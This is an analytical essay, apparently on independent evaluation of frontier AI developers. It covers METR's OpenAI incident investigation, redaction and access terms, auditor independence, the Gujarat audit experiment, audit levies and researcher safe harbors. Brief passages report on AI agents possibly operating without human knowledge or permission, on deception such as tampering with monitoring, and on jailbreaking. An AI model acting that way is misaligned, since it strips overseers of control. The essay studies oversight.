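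The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR had to delegate much of the reading to it and found that it made mistakes and was often too charitable to the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A competitor's model might have been better, but OpenAI would presumably have objected to sending it confidential transcripts.

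### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. One of the seven questions was how the agents reasoned, and a paraphrase is weaker evidence of that than the original words.

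The report begins with a redaction statement. METR declares that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions." One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The statement is useful because METR could have withheld or qualified it, which would have alerted readers to a problem. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

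OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made some changes to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It wrote that it still stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

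Few organizations would admit this voluntarily, and the admission makes METR's other disclosures easier to believe. It also suggests that any distortion would favor OpenAI, because METR had a reason to soften its wording and none to exaggerate OpenAI's failings. Even readers who allow for a mild tone can't account for any point that METR decided to leave out.

Mother Jones concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study," citing the short visit and the reliance on AI agents. It quoted Greenblatt as saying that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR, by contrast, called the investigation an excellent precedent, noting that OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still going on and had given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

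Mother Jones' criticism applies better to the first two days than to the finished report, which rests on most of the relevant messages and transcripts. The magazine's objection that a developer should not have the final say on what outsiders investigate is stronger. METR's agreement sets a good precedent for sharing data after an incident, but other developers who copied all of it could also choose the dates and exclude questions about their safeguards.

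### Four developers in one report

METR had already tried a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. It found that the agents plausibly could start on a small scale but could not make such an operation highly robust.

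Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor changes in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish its evaluation reports.

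Assessing several companies together has some advantages for the evaluator. The assessment covered a fixed period, February 16 to March 16, so it did not depend on when any company released a model. The report might still have gone ahead if one company had withdrawn. METR could also publish a sensitive fact without naming the company it came from, which is hard in a report about one developer.

The drawback of anonymity is that a customer or regulator who reads about a weakness may not learn which company has it. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. A comparison might have pressured the weakest company to improve, but it might also have persuaded that company not to take part again.

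Any company could also leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this to keep good working relationships, but it also means the public cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when it saw what METR had found. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

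METR's redaction statement was unqualified, although the companies had removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the main assessment. An unqualified statement therefore means that the evaluator still believes its conclusions, but readers may not have seen all the interesting evidence.

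### Testing the terms against AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms among themselves so that each does not have to bargain alone. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and AVERI on the program of the Forum's launch event. Conrad Stosz, now at Transluce, Charles Foster, now at METR, and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio helped write the Forum's AEF-1 standard, according to Kalkar and colleagues. METR's terms with OpenAI should therefore be a fair test of how much of the evaluators' own standard a leading evaluator can obtain.

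AEF-1 sets requirements for both the developer and the evaluator. The table compares the Hugging Face terms with AEF-1's main requirements, as SecureBio describes and applies them.

| AEF-1 requirement | Hugging Face terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enough access and resources, with any shortfall disclosed | Six days, about 1,300 transcripts and $400,000 in credits, but no use of the main model; METR disclosed the gaps | Access fell short; disclosure met |
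| No organizational or financial control by the developer | METR took free credits but no payment | Met |
| Disclosure of potential conflicts of interest | METR disclosed the credits and its concern about future invitations | Met for these two conflicts |
| Evaluator decides the methods and controls the analysis and writing | METR designed the analysis; OpenAI set the dates, added a question and commented on the draft | Partly met |
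| Enough detail for readers to interpret the results | METR described its data, tools and errors at length; OpenAI allowed thirty raw excerpts | Mostly met |
| No redaction to hide unfavorable findings | OpenAI could redact any non-public information; METR described no ban on hiding bad news | Not guaranteed |
| Statement of whether redactions affect the conclusions | METR put one on the first page | Met |

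METR did best on the requirements it could meet by itself, such as refusing payment and disclosing its limits. The terms fell short where OpenAI had to give something up. Any voluntary standard that only evaluators have adopted has this weakness, because an evaluator with a poor deal can largely comply by describing the deal honestly. The test is also slightly unfair to OpenAI, because AEF-1 is meant for evaluations of AI systems. Twenty business days is often a sensible minimum for those, but an investigation of a recent attack may need to report sooner.

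AEF-1's rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest have also drawn criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month or hopes to work there can truthfully answer no. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. When METR assessed Anthropic in the fall, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

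A rival developer could also control an evaluator without breaking the rule that the company under assessment can't control its evaluator. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire as an example. It is one of the four organizations now working inside OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not necessarily prevent the assessment. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

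A longer list of disclosures would easily close these gaps, but Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address. An evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason to please the company, even if it takes no money and owns no shares. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face report confirms that this can affect how an evaluator writes. Disclosing the pressure doesn't reduce it. A developer could reduce it by committing in advance to several years of access, whatever the evaluator finds.

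In September, AI Evaluator Forum asked for stronger terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted frontier developers to limit confidentiality agreements and let evaluators speak directly to company boards. Redaction would have a time limit and would be allowed only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators would also get protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continued even if their findings embarrassed the company.

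### The November agreements

OpenAI met some of these conditions in the agreements it made two months later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to discuss the agreement's conditions and limits in public as an essential part of the agreement. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the terms themselves were confidential. thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavorable. The terms METR described for the Hugging Face investigation included no such limit.

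Under the contract described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A developer might hesitate to refuse a reasonable request if it knows the refusal will become public.

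If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter and can block a release. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can therefore take a dispute above the managers whose work it is assessing, although its final appeal is still to people who help govern OpenAI.

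Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is stricter than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. METR's August report was mostly about a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and under Transluce's terms, METR could have given those findings to the committee but not to the public. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

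*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure periods, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when evaluators find that a developer's safety claim is wrong, since customers may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

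### Talking to employees

An access agreement covers what evaluators may do, but the employees they want to talk to must still follow their employer's rules. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information, according to CNBC. Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI disputed their account and told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

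The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an employee breaks a rule about sensitive information by telling an evaluator something useful, the company can call the disclosure a security matter and the employee can call it part of the job. Outsiders can't say whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed.

The dismissals could still discourage other employees from talking. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account comes from someone in a dispute with OpenAI, but it would be natural for staff to become more careful after three colleagues lost their jobs. An evaluator might then get all the documents the agreement promises but no advice from staff on which ones to read first.

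The November agreements set some rules for these conversations. Assessors can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally, according to WXPR. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so publicly, thezvi reports.

This rule protects OpenAI from having a mistaken remark published as fact. It also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the public report, though Apollo can still investigate it as a lead. Asking OpenAI to confirm the information could reveal who supplied it if only a few people knew. The Forum's September letter asked for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for protection against retaliation, but only for evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them.

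## Who pays the auditor and who picks it

Developers are often willing to help fund the evaluators they give access to. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it. Anthropic also pays Accenture's evaluators. This is the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

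METR relies on donations instead. Its backers include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and it earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office. METR noted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that its standard policy is to accept free use of AI companies' models but no money from them.

METR also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, including gifts that employees direct but do not make themselves. Its policy used to be looser, and in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes was open to employees' donations as long as none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of METR's funding. The ban could become expensive in spring 2027, when more of Anthropic's employees can give their shares away. METR will have to turn down that money, which evaluators with weaker rules can accept.

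METR can be strict because it raised so much from donors this year, but a commercial start-up such as Vals AI has to charge somebody. Donations can also leave an organization dependent on one source. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and few other donors could replace that much. But a donor usually has less at stake in the result of a particular audit than the audited company does.

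### Four levels of audit

The importance of who pays depends partly on what the auditor is looking for. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which cover only what an evaluator can see and for how long.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost | Rules on money |
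|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | The developer may pay; the auditor discloses conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | The developer may pay; the auditor needs other sources of income |
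| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | The money must not come from the audited company |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | No separate rule; governments would probably take part |

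When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, evaluators had reached only AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The cost estimates are rough. Automation could lower the costs, unless auditors spend the savings on more computing power.

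The ban on taking the developer's money starts at AAL-3, where auditors stop assuming that the company is broadly honest. An auditor who may have to catch a company lying should not be paid by it. But an auditor who depends on the developer's money could also excuse negligence or cherry-picked results, which an AAL-2 audit is supposed to find. Brundage and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say it would be better to move away from direct payment before the industry grows much further. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and with a few weeks left, Anthropic is still paying Accenture directly.

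Limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client would help keep the auditor independent. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for less advanced AI companies.

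An auditor's conflict of interest would be worse if it also sold other services to the same client. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, it paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which left Andersen auditing work it had helped design.

### Why an auditor may go easy on its client

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, set out the classic argument in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor has to spend time learning a new client's business, and the client loses time if it switches auditors, so an auditor already in place can expect to charge more than its later audits cost. The auditor has a reason to keep the client happy so that it doesn't lose this future profit. It also has a reason to be honest, because its other clients may leave if they learn that it covered something up.

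In simplified form, an auditor does better by going easy when

p × F > q × L

Here F is the profit the auditor expects from this client in future years, and p is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing the client. L is what the auditor would lose if someone exposed a lenient report, and q is the chance of exposure.

Suppose the specialized nonprofit starts charging the developer and expects a profit of $200,000 a year for five years, so F is $1 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, it costs the nonprofit $500,000 on average. If being exposed for a lenient report would cost the nonprofit $4 million in other work and has a 5% chance of happening, a lenient report costs $200,000 on average, so the nonprofit does better financially by being lenient. If a second evaluator repeated some of the tests and raised the chance of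 exposure to 20%, a lenient report would cost $800,000 on average, and the nonprofit would do better by being honest.

Credit ratings offer some evidence for this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

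DeAngelo concluded that large auditors are more trustworthy, because each client matters less to them and they have more to lose. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest auditors in the world, but Brundage and colleagues note that its internal incentives favored keeping clients satisfied. A partner whose career depends on one account may have far more at stake in it than the firm does. AI evaluators are much smaller, so DeAngelo's argument gives little reason to trust them.

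An evaluator that takes no fee has no F to protect, but it does have future access. If A is the value of that access, the condition becomes

p × A > q × L

Access to unreleased models lets an evaluator do research that few others can, which attracts donors and staff. This puts evaluators under pressure to keep their access, as METR's admission about its drafting shows.

The pressure disappears when nobody can take the access away. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR needed no help from the companies and A was close to zero.

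Changing who pays would therefore remove F from the calculation but leave A in place.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

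The scheme's formal rules already included stronger safeguards than AI evaluation has. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Yet plants that reported paying for an audit gave an average price of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and concluded that auditors often failed to take all the required measurements.

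Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around two large cities and randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other plants carried on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
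- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

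Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors there did not expect these visits, and the results did not affect their pay, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with real pollution under both systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
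| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with back-checks, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 standard deviations too low |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

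The reform also changed how individual firms reported, rather than only replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

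How the regulator punished plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the average effect is less certain, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

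Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which parts did the work

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, but two results offer hints. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Accuracy pay probably helped, but it started at all these plants at once, and something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old rules also became more accurate if they had recently had a back-check.

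Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant will look for a lenient one. If a fund assigns auditors but pays them too little, the auditors will skip the measurements. If auditors get higher pay without back-checks, they can keep the extra money and change nothing.

The pooled or government funding for AI audits that Anthropic favors would reproduce only one of the four parts, so it might achieve little by itself. If developers still chose the evaluators and nobody repeated the tests, the most important incentives would stay the same.

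### What may not carry over to AI

In Gujarat, a back-checker could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare the result with a legal limit. No similar measurement exists for whether a developer's models pose a "very low" risk of catastrophe, so a fund could not easily pay a bonus for a correct answer. It could pay a second evaluator to repeat some tests on the same version of a model. That would catch invented or careless results, but it would be less useful against a report that interprets accurate results too favorably.

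In AI, softened wording is probably a bigger risk than made-up numbers. The auditors in Gujarat made up numbers, but there is no sign that established AI evaluators do so.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, and more volunteered for the experiment than it needed. A random draw among evaluators who can test a frontier model for biological risks might have only two or three candidates. Some would need weeks to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need this kind of preparation. A non-renewable three-year term would give an AI auditor time to learn without letting the developer use the prospect of another contract as influence.

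Gujarat's auditors also had legal backing, because a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. A frontier AI developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can usually refuse to let it in. A law that makes audits compulsory, as Illinois's will from 2028, prevents a company from going without an auditor, but the company may still be able to choose a lenient one.

Duflo and colleagues also caution that their study covered only two years, and that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. That could happen sooner in AI evaluation, because the field is small and many people in it know one another.

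Even so, the behavior of the firms that worked under both sets of rules is unlikely to be peculiar to Indian textile plants. They had the same staff and equipment under both, and presumably the same ethical standards. Anthropic chooses evaluators that have expertise and own no shares in the company, but those criteria could not have been used to distinguish honest audits from false ones in Gujarat.

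### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes fields, and developers collectively, through a compulsory levy that pays for shared auditing. They do not recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Insurers are attractive candidates to hire auditors because they lose money when an auditor misses a danger. But an insurer will pay to study a risk only if it covers that risk, and insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI from their policies. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million also loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst disasters. Insurers might also keep audit results private.

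A regulator could pay auditors from taxes, which would be close to the Gujarat model if it also assigned them to developers. Developers would then have no direct control over the money. But the budget would depend on politics, and a government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not want harsh audits. Brundage and colleagues add that government agencies struggle to match private salaries, which is one reason for a regulator to hire outside auditors instead of doing all the work itself.

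American financial auditing offers a partial model. After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the PCAOB's budget. Listed companies fund most of it through an annual fee based on their market value, so a company cannot lower its fee by complaining about an inspection.

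The fee pays only for the overseer, though, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In effect, the United States adopted Gujarat's back-checks but not its random assignment or central payment. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

PCAOB oversight has had mixed results. According to Brundage and colleagues, its inspections have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail. They still want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would be a considerable improvement, since nobody currently inspects AI auditors' work. But it would only make poor audits more likely to be exposed, and the developer would still control the auditor's future income and access.

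### What a small levy would buy

Suppose the frontier developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year and pay a levy of 0.1%:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The fund's $100 million would pay for 100 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. If the fund paid a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the audits in full, the average cost would rise to $1.2 million and the money would cover 83. The same sum could instead pay for a year of continuous AAL-3 oversight of 20 companies, at $5 million each.

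Finding enough auditors would be harder. METR's four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the fall, or nearly a year of work for one person. A hundred audits of that size would occupy almost 100 people for a year, in a field of only a few hundred. A levy that started at full size would probably drive up salaries before it produced many more audits. It could start lower, or the revenue from its first years could go mostly to training.

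Donors such as Coefficient Giving could already afford this. But a levy would not depend on anyone's generosity, and developers could not stop paying because they disliked a report.

The developers would still have to agree on how to divide the bill, or a legislature would have to decide for them. Suppose there are four developers. Developer D is small but sells a model that is very good at hacking and has weak safeguards, so a regulator assigns D 30% of the industry's total risk.

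| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $25 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| B | $25 billion | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| C | $10 billion | $25 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| D | $5 billion | $25 million | $5 million | $30 million |

Equal shares are simple, and no developer can claim more influence because it pays more. But D would pay 0.5% of its revenue and A only about 0.04%. A would gain commercially, since the charge would burden its smaller rivals and discourage new ones. If the payers had votes, the three smaller companies could outvote A, but only if they could pay the charge and stay in business.

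If each developer paid the same share of its revenue, 0.1%, the split would seem fairer. Developer A would then supply 60% of the budget, four times the 15% limit that other fields set for an auditor's dependence on one client. If A won an exemption or moved to another country, the fund would have to cancel more than half its audits. The fund's managers would have a strong reason to keep A happy, as an auditor does with its largest client.

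Charging by risk would give D a reason to improve its safeguards, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever calculates the risk. A developer that persuaded the regulator to attribute ten percentage points of the risk to its competitors instead would save $10 million a year, so spending millions on lawyers and lobbyists could be worthwhile. If the calculation used audit findings, every critical report would raise a developer's bill and make it even less willing to show auditors anything.

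Collecting the money according to revenue and spending it according to risk is probably the most sensible combination. D would pay $5 million but might get as many audits as A. Start-ups below a minimum revenue would pay nothing but would still be subject to audits. The fund could limit A's influence by giving payers no votes and keeping a year's budget in reserve, so that losing one company's payments would not immediately stop the work.

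### When the payer becomes the gatekeeper

A fund that pays all the auditors would also decide who gets to be one. Today, an evaluator that OpenAI turns down can approach Anthropic or ask a donor to support work on public models. An evaluator that fell out with a single fund might have no other funder. Some rejections would be honest mistakes, since reviewers often disagree about which of several good applicants is best.

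Whoever runs the fund might also deliberately bias the choice of auditor. If the developers' own association ran it, companies would jointly control a choice that each now makes alone. One such association, the Frontier Model Forum, already manages the AI Safety Fund. A government could favor evaluators who share its politics.

The danger of favoritism comes mostly from letting one body do everything. One organization could collect the levy, another could certify auditors against published criteria, and a random draw could assign them. In Gujarat, the researchers offered the work to every auditor of the right class that the regulator had certified. When too many accepted, each got a share of plants based on how many audit teams it had, so the people who held the money had no opportunity to reward a favorite.

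The certifying body would still be a gatekeeper, but a weaker one, because it could reject an evaluator but could not choose which developer the evaluator tested or how much it earned. A right of appeal would help. Keeping private donations outside the system would also help, because an evaluator that failed certification could then keep testing public models and publish its findings.

Certification could easily shut out small groups. Brundage and colleagues want several tiers of certification, with endorsements for particular specialties, and expect lead auditors to hire subcontractors. A professor with two students could not audit a whole company but might qualify to run the biology tests for a lead auditor.

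They might be even more useful as back-checkers. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat were barred from auditing plants in the experiment, so they had no future contracts there to protect. A university group that did not want to become an auditor would be in much the same position. It would need access to the same version of the model that the first evaluator tested, and a guarantee that the developer could not exclude it next time.

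No payment system can force a developer to grant access, but an auditor can penalize refusal. If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditing standards already provide. A developer with a safe model would then have something to lose by keeping the auditor out. An auditor could apply this rule much more freely if the developer had no say in whether the auditor got its next job.

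## Researchers who have no agreement with the developer

Most people who study frontier models have no agreement with the developer beyond its terms of service. A professor and two students, for example, can test a new model once it is on sale and publish whatever they find, but the developer can close their account because of the prompts they send.

### Testing through a public account

To learn whether a model gives dangerous help, researchers have to try to make it do so. That includes jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the model ignores its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar attacks, without saying clearly when research would be exempt. Other companies have since added such rules. From January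 2026, for example, the social network X banned jailbreaking meant to override safety controls (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Plenty of useful research breaks no rules, such as measuring how often a model gets medical questions wrong.

Refusals are hard for outside researchers to interpret, because a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the interface may have cut the answer off.

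Thorough testing is also slow and expensive. Suppose the group has 200 questions and wants to catch dangerous answers that appear once in 1,000 attempts. It needs about 3,000 attempts per question, or 600,000 in all. At two cents each, the attempts would cost $12,000, twelve times a typical research credit. If the developer limits the account to 50 requests a minute, the test will take more than eight days of continuous running.

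The developer may change the model after a researcher tests it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of online services often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after a fix. If another group repeats the test three months later and gets a different result, nobody outside the company can tell whether the first researcher made a mistake or the developer fixed the model. Once the developer withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

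Published information fills only some of the gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index changed its questions and added companies. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test score comes from memorized answers.

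### Suspensions and lawsuits

The best-documented suspension involves the artist Reid Southen, who found that the image generator Midjourney had what Southen and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney's terms also warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

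Southen co-wrote the safe harbor paper, so this account gives only one side. Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did this research anyway, so it can't show how many others were too afraid to try. Researchers who are afraid of a company have little reason to give examples of discouraged research, though Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said real examples would help the case for legal protection. He spoke at an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

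A researcher who loses an account has to appeal like any other customer. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to company figures reproduced by the campaign site No AI Lockout. About 3% of appeals succeeded. Most of the banned users were probably spammers or more serious abusers, and the figures do not separate out researchers. But a researcher with a good case would compete for attention with nearly 300 other appeals a day.

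Lawsuits are a more remote danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorized access to their computers, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections. OpenAI has accused *The New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT while preparing a copyright suit against the company. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's policy also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

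Researchers can also get into trouble with the government. In June 2026 Anthropic brought in a well-known bug hunter to help assess a problem that Amazon had reported in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Trump administration then cast this researcher as a "radical Democrat," according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). An independent researcher would lack the backing this one had from Anthropic, and no developer's promise could protect them from similar treatment.

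### The safe harbor proposal

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, one of which was a legal safe harbor. Under it, the developer would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed published rules. It would waive the terms of service that forbid such tests, and if someone else sued the researcher, it would make known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection would depend on researchers' conduct, so a student would qualify on the same terms as a professor, and the developer would not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

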